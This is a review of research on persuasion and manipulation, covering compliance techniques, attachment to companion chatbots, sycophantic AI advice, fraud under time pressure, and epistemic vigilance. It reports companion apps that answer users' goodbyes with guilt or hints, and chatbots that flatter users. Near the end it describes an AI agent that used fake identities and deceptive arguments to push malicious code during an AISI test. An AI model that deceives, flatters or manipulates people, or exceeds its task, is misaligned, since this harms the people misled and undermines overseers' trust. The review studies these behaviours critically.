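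Later experiments found much smaller effects. Meta-analyses of the foot-in-the-door technique found an average correlation with compliance of between 0.1 and 0.2. A correlation of 0.1 is roughly the difference between 45% and 55% of people agreeing. For the door-in-the-face technique, Feeley, Anker and Aloe (2012) found an average correlation of 0.13 with agreeing to a request and 0.05 with carrying it out. The latter was not statistically significant.

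Even a trivial similarity can produce liking. Burger and colleagues (2004) had a stranger ask students for comments on an essay, and 62% agreed if they had just learned that she shared their birthday, compared with 34% otherwise.

The evidence for Cialdini's six principles is uneven. Reciprocity and social proof have the best support from field experiments. Hunt Allcott (2011) analysed trials of social proof with about 600,000 American households and found that electricity use fell by 2% when households received letters comparing their use with their neighbours'. Researchers have often tested commitment in the field, but the effects are usually small. Field studies of authority, such as those in which nurses took orders by telephone, are few, old and small. Liking rests mostly on laboratory experiments and on surveys of events such as Tupperware parties, where guests' friendship with the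 host helps predict what they buy. The best-known evidence for scarcity is a laboratory study in which students found cookies more desirable when the jar held two rather than ten.

### Why people respond socially to machines

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that isn't human. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum discovered that a simple program could produce this reaction when he wrote ELIZA, which he described in 1966. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for keywords, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and put the result into a stock phrase. If a user typed "I am worried about my exams", ELIZA might reply "Why are you worried about your exams?" Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room.

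Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass described experiments on such reactions in *The Media Equation* (1996). In one, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave higher ratings when they answered on that computer than on another one, as people do when someone asks them for feedback face to face. In another, a computer praised people's play in a guessing game. The players felt better about their performance and liked the computer more, even when the experimenters had told them that the praise was unrelated to how well they played. Participants generally denied that they thought of computers as people, so Nass concluded that the social habits were automatic.

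Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2023 and did not find the effect. She suggested that people are now used to desktop computers and react this way only to newer technology. Chatbots also give much stronger social cues than 1990s computers did. Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2021) found that users were more likely to give feedback if a customer-service chatbot had first made a smaller request, which is called the foot-in-the-door technique.

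People who want company seem especially ready to see a chatbot as human. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. In the Replika group, the more people wanted someone to talk to on the first day, the more human qualities they later attributed to the chatbot (r = 0.40). Their loneliness on the first day did not predict this. Some people in the word-game group also attributed mental states to the games.

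### What warmth, memory and availability add

*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) points out that a companion chatbot is available at any hour for little or no money, and that its users needn't worry about annoying it. A human friend sleeps, gets bored and has her own problems. The effect of availability alone on attachment is hard to measure, because nearly every chatbot is always available.

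Warmth and memory are easier to vary. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third of them had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. The researchers altered the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", using a single number to set the strength. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, talked about themselves and showed interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal and distant. The researchers also randomised whether the model could use earlier conversations and whether people discussed emotional or political topics.

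On scales from 0 to 100, people who talked to a warm version of the AI felt about 10 points more understood than those who talked to a cold one. Their sadness when conversations ended and their desire for future AI companionship were each 6 points higher. Reliance, which included acting on the model's advice, rose by only 3 points, while talking about emotional topics raised reliance by 9. Warmth therefore changed how people felt about the AI more than what they did with its advice. The trial did not test whether attachment made people easier to persuade.

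Attachment peaked at half the maximum warmth, and people liked the warmest version less. The typical model released in 2025 scored a little over a quarter of the maximum, so ordinary chatbots were already moving towards the level that produced the most attachment.

Participants clearly noticed when the model had memory, but it had almost no effect on how much they liked the model or how attached they became. It made the model seem slightly more like a friend. Memory may have added so little because, even without it, the warm versions already seemed to people to tailor their replies.

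People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew in all groups, and slightly faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can come to want something more while liking it less. About 23% of participants fitted that pattern. Talking to a warm version rather than a cold one raised that share by about 4 percentage points, and combining warmth with emotional topics raised it by about 9.

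"Dependency" is a strong word for these changes in ratings, since many people who talked to a cold version also fitted the pattern. Sadness grew mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. People in Baumeister and Leary's training groups were also affected by the approaching end of a relationship, without being addicted to it.

### When users try to leave

After Kirk and colleagues' trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI. A goodbye signals that a user is about to leave, and many companion apps earn more if the user stays. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these apps respond to goodbyes. In 200 conversations on each of six apps, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye.

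| App | Farewells that got a manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The replies included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, claims that the companion would suffer, hints that it had something more to tell, and role-played physical restraint. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none of these. The audit can't show whether the other companies designed these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, some of which may have been written to be clingy.

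De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages. After the polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. When the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent an average of 3.6 messages, up from 0.2 after the polite farewell. When it said that it existed only for the user and begged them not to go, they stayed for 42 seconds.

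The researchers also asked how people felt when they read the reply. Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five manipulative replies, because some people stayed to object. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the extra messages. Of 250 people who kept writing, about 43% answered politely, and three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. Some tried not to hurt the chatbot's feelings, and one offered to talk again that evening.

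These effects don't depend on a relationship. In a second experiment, the hint worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15. Guilt might matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for months, but neither experiment tested this. Asking what somebody was about to say is also a reasonable response, so the hint exploits people only if what follows isn't worth hearing.

When another 1,137 people read the replies, the pleading and the physical restraint made them much more likely to say they would stop using the app. The subtler hint did not, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tested these replies for both extra use and lost customers would therefore probably choose the hint.

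### Loneliness and support

People who use chatbots heavily are often lonelier, but that doesn't show that the chatbots made them lonely. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time on it ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month might talk to ChatGPT more and see friends less. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot. After the first week, average dependence was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

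Randomised trials found little overall harm. The Replika users in Guingrich and Graziano's study did not differ significantly from the word-game players in loneliness or social health, although only 155 people finished, so the study could have missed a small effect. Users who saw Replika as more human reported that it had helped their relationships more, but seeing it as more human was not linked to their scores on a separate measure of social health. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion.

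Kirk and colleagues likewise found that a month of talking to a warm AI left people's emotional and social health no better or worse than a month with a cold one. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with a separate group who talked to the AI only once suggests that the political conversations helped a little and the emotional ones had no effect.

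The benefits of AI companionship are clearer over short periods. In other experiments published in 2025, De Freitas, the same two co-authors and Stefano Puntoni found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos did. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the relief. In a 2024 survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, 30 said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no control group, but it would be wrong to dismiss those answers.

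The evidence is stronger for chatbots designed for treatment. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to a waiting list or to four weeks with Therabot, a chatbot trained on therapeutic conversations. The Therabot users improved more, and their symptoms of depression fell by about half on average. Staff supervised the conversations, and a waiting list is a weak comparison, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary companion app would have the same effect.

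### Flattery and advice

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, and training on users' approval can encourage it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. On general advice questions, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do in 39% of cases, and the models' rate averaged 48 percentage points higher. This comparison counts only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which were fewer than a third of a typical model's replies, so it probably overstates how often users hear outright approval. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

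The researchers then tested how such advice affects people. In two experiments with 1,605 Americans, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which the forum had blamed the writer, then read a reply that either took their side or blamed them. In a third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Participants in all three experiments rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

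| Effect of approving advice, compared with disapproving advice | Imagined disputes | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.0 and +1.5 points | +1.0 point |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.5 and −1.0 points | −0.5 points |

When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. People also trusted the approving model 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

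Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group. They instructed the "non-sycophantic" chatbot in the third experiment to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The gaps in the table therefore combine the effects of flattery and criticism, and either could account for most of them. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the third experiment, so some participants who refused to apologise may have been right.

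In the experiments, what a reply said about the dispute mattered far more than how friendly it sounded. The researchers wrote some replies in the style of a close friend and others in a neutral, machine-like style, and the style had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or whether they would make amends. Telling people that a human had written the reply made them trust it more but did not change its influence on their judgement. Approving replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, so part of their effect may have come from what they left out.

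Even an ideal reasoner would become more confident after hearing approval from an adviser she believed to be honest. Suppose a chatbot sides with 90% of users who are in the right and 51% of those in the wrong. Its approval has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, so a user who is 50% sure she was right should become 64% sure. If she thinks it sides with only 10% of users in the wrong, as a frank friend would, the ratio is 9 and she becomes 90% sure. In one of the experiments, approval had more influence on participants who thought the adviser was objective, which fits this explanation. Many participants called the approving chatbot fair or honest.

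### Reports of delusion

Doctors and journalists have described people who developed delusions during long conversations with a chatbot that agreed with them. Joseph Pierre and colleagues published one such case in 2025. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her she wasn't crazy. She had also slept very little and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

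A case report can show that something happened and suggest how, but it can't show how often it happens or whether the person would have become ill anyway. Someone who is already developing a delusion may seek out a chatbot because it will discuss the delusion for as long as they like. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people, but the company did not say how many would have had such symptoms without ChatGPT.

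The trials can't rule out rare harms such as delusions. If four weeks of use caused a delusion in one person in 10,000, a trial the size of Kirk and colleagues' would probably contain no cases, while a service with hundreds of millions of users would cause tens of thousands. After one conversation, Cheng and colleagues' participants became surer that they were right about an ordinary quarrel, a much milder change than losing touch with reality.

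## Decisions under time pressure, stress and isolation

Pressure can affect a decision within minutes, while attachment takes time to build. People who are in a hurry, frightened or distracted check less before they decide, and people who are alone have nobody to check for them. Fraudsters combine these conditions, but psychologists have mostly studied them one at a time, with mixed results.

### Why haste causes mistakes

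*The speed-accuracy tradeoff* by Heitz (2014) reviews over a century of research on how accuracy depends on speed, in species from bumblebees to humans. In the leading models, people collect evidence piece by piece and decide once it favours one answer by a certain amount, called the threshold. Someone in a hurry lowers the threshold and decides sooner, on less evidence.

Suppose a man gets a call from someone who claims to work for his bank, and he has no idea at first whether to believe it. He can check clues that each point to the truth 75% of the time, which gives each a likelihood ratio of 3. He decides once one side leads by a given number of clues. The last column shows what happens if the caller is a fraudster who has planted a misleading first clue.

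| Lead he waits for | Clues he needs on average | Chance he is right | Chance he is right after a planted first clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75% | 0% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 90% | 68% |
| 3 | 5.6 | 96% | 89% |

If a fraudster plants a false first clue, a target who has time to wait until one option leads by three clues loses only 7 percentage points of accuracy, but one who decides on the first clue makes the choice the fraudster wanted. Rats faced a similar problem in *Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus*, where each flash of light had a 75% chance of appearing on the side with the reward. Most of the 32 rats were right more often when they waited for more flashes.

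Deciding fast can be rational. Heitz reports that people set the amount of evidence they require before deciding close to the level that earns the most reward for the time spent. A false deadline exploits this. Someone who believes that thieves will empty their account in ten minutes has a reason not to spend twenty minutes checking. Their mistake is believing the deadline. An ideal reasoner could make the same mistake, but would also treat the deadline as evidence about the caller. If 80% of fraudulent callers set a deadline and only 10% of real banks do, someone who thought fraud was 50% likely should raise that estimate to 89% on hearing one.

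Under pressure, people also examine fewer kinds of evidence. In *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception*, participants most probably used all four cues when they had no deadline, three under moderate time pressure and two under intense pressure. According to *Exploring Shopper's Browsing Behavior and Attention Level with an EEG Biosensor Cap*, John Payne and colleagues found that people work faster and become slightly more selective under moderate pressure, and skim under heavy pressure. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* cites Wright's finding that people in a hurry also rely more on negative information, so a warning would sway them more than a promise.

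The same seems to hold for advice from machines. Fan and colleagues cite studies in which people with tight deadlines tended to follow an AI's suggestions, while people with more time could check them. The extra time made people more accurate but also led them to accept more suggestions, presumably because many were good.

Time pressure can weaken a bias. Pettibone gave people two, four, six or eight seconds to look at three options, one of them a decoy like the print-only subscription in Ariely's experiment. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* reports that the decoy had less influence when people had less time. A decoy probably works only on people who have time to compare the options.

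### Countdown timers and last chances

Sellers create time pressure with limited-time offers. *Product presentation in the live-streaming context* reviews research suggesting that shoppers under time pressure look for less information, especially from unbiased sources, and pay less attention to risks. Arunesh Mathur and colleagues (2019) searched about 11,000 shopping websites and found countdown timers on 361 of them. Roughly 40% of the timers were deceptive, for example because the offer continued after the time ran out.

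Appeals to urgency and scarcity have little effect on ordinary shoppers. Will Browne and Mike Swarbrick Jones (2017) analysed 6,700 experiments on retail websites and estimated that urgency messages such as countdown timers raised revenue per visitor by 1.5%, and low-stock messages by 2.9%. Both analysts worked for a company that helped retailers run such experiments, so they had no obvious reason to understate the results. A shopper who doubts a countdown timer can safely close the page, but someone who believes that the police are coming for her doesn't think she can safely ignore the threat.

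### Stress and risky choices

Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand (2016) combined 32 sets of data on 1,829 people, comparing those who had just been put under stress in a laboratory with those who had not. Stress made people seek rewards and take risks slightly more (d = 0.17), which means about 57% of stressed people scored above the average unstressed person. The effect was larger (d = 0.26) in tasks where taking risks was a bad strategy, and practically zero in the others.

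Later work has not settled the matter. In *Stress and risk*, Parslow and Rose (2022) put some of their 194 participants through a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of a group, then asked everyone to choose between pairs of coin-toss gambles. Stress had no significant effect on how much risk people took, and a Bayesian analysis also favoured no effect. However, the experiment was only large enough to reliably detect a medium-sized effect and could easily have missed an effect size of 0.17.

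Parslow and Rose list 16 earlier studies with similar methods. Five found that people took more risks after stress, at least among some participants. Three found that they took fewer, three found both effects and five found no significant effect. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. In one of the studies, people were more cautious 5 and 18 minutes after the stress but took more risks 28 minutes after it.

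Careless mistakes may explain some of the rest. Suppose two women each prefer the riskier gamble in eight choices out of ten. One always picks the gamble she prefers. The other picks the wrong one by accident a fifth of the time, so she chooses the riskier gamble 6.8 times on average and seems more cautious than she is. If stress causes such slips, it will appear to change people's attitude to risk. Only two of the 16 studies took any account of this.

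There is also no good evidence that stress makes people prefer smaller, earlier payments to larger, later ones. The meta-analysis *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* found a small average shift towards the earlier payments, but the margin of error ran from a medium-sized shift in that direction to a small shift in the other.

The effects of stress on thinking are clearer. According to *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), another meta-analysis, stress impairs working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it, and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between ways of thinking. Experiments by Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf, cited in Shields et al. (2016), show that stress also makes people act more from habit and less toward a goal. A frightened person may therefore struggle to remember a caller's earlier statements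 and notice that they conflict, and may fall back on a habit such as doing what officials ask.

A persuader can exploit stress even when it makes people more cautious. *Making decisions immediately post-stress* found that people chose a risky option less often after stress, and suggests that the safe option took less effort to think about. Fraudsters who pose as bank staff commonly tell people to move their money to a "safe account", which makes refusing seem risky to anyone who believes them.

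### Fatigue and mental load

Many people assume that tired targets are easier to persuade because their willpower has run out. In 1998, Baumeister and his colleagues developed this idea into the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited supply. They sat hungry students in front of fresh chocolate biscuits but let some eat only radishes. Those students gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for students who could eat the chocolate.

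A 2010 meta-analysis of nearly 200 experiments testing the theory that a few minutes of self-control weaken people's resistance found an average effect of d = 0.62. But when 23 laboratories ran the same test on 2,141 people in 2016, the effect was 0.04, and a 2021 project with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people found 0.06, both close to zero. These results removed most of the support for the theory, but because the laboratories used short tasks, they do not show that people decide well after a night without sleep.

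A famous study of judges has a similar weakness. Shai Danziger and colleagues (2011) found that Israeli parole boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and that the rate recovered after a meal break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the boards did not hear cases in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to succeed, usually came last before a break.

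The evidence is better for mental load, meaning a second task that competes for attention. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (1993) found that distraction made people act on claims they had been told were false. Students read crime reports in which the false statements were printed in red, then recommended a prison sentence. Some also had to watch for certain digits on the screen as they read. These distracted students recommended about 11 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6 years when they made it look milder. Students who could concentrate recommended 7 and 6 years.

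Cognitive load can help or hurt a persuader, depending on how strong the arguments are. Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock (1976) played students a message about tuition fees while the students kept track of Xs flashing on a screen. Distraction made weak arguments more persuasive, because students thought of fewer objections, but it made strong arguments less persuasive. An AI with a weak case might therefore benefit from long, fast replies that are hard to follow, although a persuader with a good case would do better with the target's full attention.

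Cognitive load can also make false testimony more persuasive. Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel (1996) falsely accused students of crashing a computer by touching a key they had been told to avoid. Among students who had typed slowly and faced no witness, 35% signed a confession and none came to believe it. Among those who had typed fast and heard a witness claim to have seen them do it, all signed and 65% came to believe it. It is reasonable to rely on a witness when one's own memory is poor, but here the fast typing had weakened the students' memories and the experimenters had supplied the witness.

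### When experts decide well at speed

Some people make good decisions under severe time pressure. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about 156 decisions. In about 80% of them, the commanders recognised the kind of situation they were in, thought of an action that usually worked, and briefly imagined carrying it out, without comparing it with other options. Klein describes a lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a house because a kitchen fire felt too hot and sounded too quiet. The floor collapsed soon afterwards, because the main fire was in the basement.

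Klein had long disagreed with Daniel Kahneman about intuition, but in 2009 they published a joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, on when to trust it. They concluded that an expert's quick judgement is reliable if the environment has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with prompt feedback. Firefighting and chess meet these conditions, while long-range political forecasting does not.

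Few people get the kind of practice with fraudsters that fire commanders get with fires. A persuader can also copy the patterns that experience has taught people to trust, such as a bank's greeting or a colleague's voice. Fires are not disguised to mislead commanders, so a commander's experience stays useful, while a bank customer's may not.

### Fraud

Fraud is the best-documented case of pressure outside the laboratory. In 2024, Americans told the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center that they had lost $16.6 billion, a third more than in 2023. The banking association UK Finance counted £1.17 billion stolen through payment fraud in the same year, including £451 million that victims were deceived into transferring themselves. The US Federal Trade Commission found that reported losses among people over 60 who had each lost more than $100,000 to someone posing as a business or government agency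 rose from $55 million in 2020 to $445 million in 2024. Many victims never report a fraud, so the true losses are higher.

In 2024, the personal finance columnist Charlotte Cowles described in *New York* magazine how she lost $50,000 in one afternoon. A caller who claimed to be from Amazon asked about a suspicious purchase and passed her to a supposed government investigator, who knew part of her social security number. He told her that criminals were using her identity and that she was also under investigation. A third man, supposedly from the CIA, offered to protect her savings. The callers kept her on the phone for hours and warned her not to tell her husband or a lawyer. She withdrew the money, put it in a shoebox and handed it to a stranger in a car.

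Almost nobody would agree to do that if a stranger proposed it at the start of a call. Cowles first agreed only to answer questions, and each later request was a small step beyond what she had already accepted, as in the foot-in-the-door technique. Fear and urgency left her little chance to think about the story as a whole, and the demand for secrecy kept her from telling the people most likely to dismiss it.

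Frank Stajano, a computer scientist at Cambridge, and Paul Wilson, a magician and expert on confidence tricks, studied such combinations in *Understanding Scam Victims* (2011). Wilson had recreated hundreds of scams on unsuspecting members of the public for the BBC series *The Real Hustle*. The two men drew seven principles from these scams: distraction, obedience to authority, following the crowd, the victim's own dishonesty, kindness, need and greed, and time pressure. They argue that people use a different decision strategy when they must make an important choice quickly, and that hustlers steer them towards a strategy that involves less reasoning.

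In one of the scams, a woman pretends to lose a valuable ring in a pub and telephones the barman to offer a large reward. An accomplice pretends to find the ring, and the barman buys it from him, expecting to keep the difference. The ring is cheap and the woman never returns. The barman has to act before the finder leaves, and he may be too embarrassed to report the scam because he was trying to make a secret profit. The programme shows that such tricks can work on ordinary people, but not how often they work or which principle matters most, since Wilson used several at once and the producers chose what to broadcast.

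AI has reduced the labour that fraud requires. Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) tested this with personalised phishing emails, which try to make the recipient click on a harmful link. They sent harmless imitations to 101 people. Only 12% of recipients clicked the link in generic emails, compared with 54% for emails by human experts and 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself. Each group had only about 25 people, so the AI and the experts were only approximately equal, but the AI cost less.

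In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gilad Gressel and colleagues had 22 people exchange messages for a week with partners they believed were human, though some were language models. When the partners finally asked them to install a harmless app, 46% complied if the AI asked and 18% if a human did. The study is too small to show how large the difference is, but it suggests that a model can build enough trust in a week for people to act on its request.

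Voice cloning also makes it harder to identify a caller by voice. In a study by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025), listeners judged a real voice and its AI clone to belong to the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were listening for fakes in a quiet experiment, so a parent who hears what sounds like their child begging for help would probably do worse.

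In these frauds, the target is deceived about who is speaking and what will happen. The pressure keeps them from checking, which they could often do with one call to a number they already know.

### What isolation removes

A friend who hears about a suspicious call has not spent two hours on the phone with the fraudster and does not feel the same fear or time pressure. Suppose a woman and her friend would each recognise a certain fraud 60% of the time. If they judge independently, at least one of them will recognise it 84% of the time. This gain disappears if the fraudster persuades the woman to keep the call secret.

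A 2019 survey by the FINRA Investor Education Foundation and its partners covered 1,408 people who had reported scams in the United States and Canada. Those who had lost money were more likely to say they had nobody to discuss the offer with. This is consistent with the idea that talking to someone helps people avoid scams, but people without close friends may also differ in other ways that affect their risk, such as how much they want company.

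A person can be cut off from independent advice even while talking to a group. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer. He suspected fraud until he joined a video call and saw what looked like the officer and several colleagues. All of them were AI-generated imitations, so the second opinion he had looked for came from the fraudsters. He transferred about $25 million.

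A user who doubts a chatbot's advice and asks it to check again does not get an independent opinion, even if the second answer sounds more careful. People who rely on one chatbot for advice may seldom ask anyone else.

### An agent with false identities

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive a real person who had not agreed to take part in any experiment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could solve a security challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, one agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused.

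NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters report, adds that an outsider, Texas computer science student Sinan Can Demir, noticed the code and posted a warning. Two accounts run by the agent replied with detailed arguments that he was wrong. Demir said the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He then consulted another AI system, Anthropic's Claude, and stood by his warning.

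The agent used both false technical arguments and a fake second supporter, so we can't tell which made Demir doubt himself. The agent had little power to hurry or isolate anyone, because the discussion was public, strangers could join it, and the maintainer lost nothing by waiting. An anxious customer on a private call has none of these protections.

In the bookshop experiments, researchers told the models to persuade people. AISI gave the agent only the security challenge, and the agent turned to deception to try to solve it. This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can start manipulating people to achieve some other goal. But the conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it could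 not solve the challenge within the rules, although it misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and most belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI is not sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. It found no resulting harm, but warns that in several cases only human vigilance prevented the agent from succeeding. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that security specialists concluded that an approval process should not depend on one person's judgement.

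## How people guard against being misled

The AI agent with false identities failed because the project's maintainer refused its code. Reports of manipulation usually focus on successful attempts, and some psychologists think this makes people seem more gullible than they are. They argue that people check what others tell them, that these checks mostly work, and that when people make mistakes, they more often reject good information than accept bad.

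### Why listeners have to be careful

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) is named for the mental checks people run on a message and its source before accepting it. In their account, listeners want information that is true and relevant, while speakers want to produce some effect in the listener, and a false statement sometimes does this better than a true one. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them until they no longer benefited from listening. People still rely heavily on what others tell them, so Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners can adjust their trust well enough for both sides to gain on average.

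They compare these checks to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust strangers not to bump into them, but they also track other people's paths, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when somebody looks careless or aggressive.

Children develop some of these checks early. In *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children’s vigilance towards deception*, Mascaro and Sperber (2009) found that three-year-olds preferred to believe a kind speaker over a mean one. Children were about four before they understood that what a known liar told them was false, and they kept improving until they were six.

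Other psychologists think that people believe first and check later. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (1990) showed people statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and told them straight afterwards whether each one was true. Those distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a monishna was. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran similar experiments with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and did not find that people automatically believed them.

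Sperber and colleagues also ask how people could notice a reason for doubt if they weren't already watching for one. The same question applies to Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people believe others until something makes them suspicious. The two theories are compatible if watching takes very little effort, as it does when pedestrians watch for people in their way.

### What people check

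*How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviews evidence that people check a message against their existing beliefs, evaluate the arguments for it, and adjust their trust to the source's competence and goodwill. Suppose a colleague tells a man that their office will close next month. He will doubt it if he knows the firm has just hired ten people. She then says that the lease runs out in three weeks and nobody has renewed it, and he can judge whether that is a good reason to believe her. If he can't tell, he can consider whether she is likely to know about the lease and whether she would gain from his looking for another job.

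People often give other people's opinions less weight than they should. In research by Logg and colleagues, participants moved less than a third of the way towards other people's estimates. If those people were as well informed as the participants, the participants should have moved at least halfway.

Checking a message against existing beliefs gives people little protection from flattery, because a welcome message easily passes that check. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan study in which 482 American adults considered an imagined dilemma, such as whether to forgive a cheating partner, and then read an AI's opinion of their choice. Participants became more confident when the AI agreed with them, but not significantly less confident when it disagreed. Those it disagreed with were also more likely to see it as machine-like. The dilemmas had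 no right answer, so participants may have seen little reason to defer to anyone.

### Reasoning as a tool for argument

*Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) proposes that reasoning evolved for argument. Speakers use it to convince listeners who won't simply take their word, and listeners use it to tell good arguments from bad ones. This would explain confirmation bias, since someone trying to win an argument needs reasons for her own side. The bias can mislead a person reasoning alone. But when two people disagree, each looks for arguments for their own side and tests the other's. Mercier regards this as an efficient division of labour in *The Social Origins of Folk Epistemology*.

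David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave students a puzzle in which they had to choose the cards that could disprove a rule. Only 9% of students working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six (15 of 20). If groups had succeeded only when they included someone who could solve the puzzle alone, about 40% would have solved it, so the discussion itself seems to have helped.

People are also stricter with other people's arguments than with their own. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues (2016) asked people to solve logic problems and give arguments for their answers, then showed them some of their own arguments as if they were another person's. More than half of the participants who didn't notice that the argument was their own rejected it, and they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

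The theory predicts that a good argument can change people's minds, so the success of AI persuaders doesn't refute it. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI arguing against conspiracy theories reduced belief by about 7 points less when it argued without facts than when it could use them. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford welcomes similar findings from an American election experiment, in which the models relied mostly on politeness and evidence. But the researchers had told the models to argue respectfully and with evidence, so the finding doesn't show what a model would do if its operator were less scrupulous.

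### Propaganda, campaigns and advertising

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail. According to UnHerd, he holds that even Nazi propaganda did not fool most Germans. The historical evidence supports him only in part. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena et al., 2015) compared places with different levels of radio exposure. It found that once the Nazis controlled the radio, broadcasts helped them recruit party members and led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities. Antisemitic broadcasts were most effective where antisemitism had long been strong, and had the opposite effect where it had been weak. The propaganda mainly worked on people already inclined to agree, as Mercier would expect, but it still did great harm by turning their prejudice into action.

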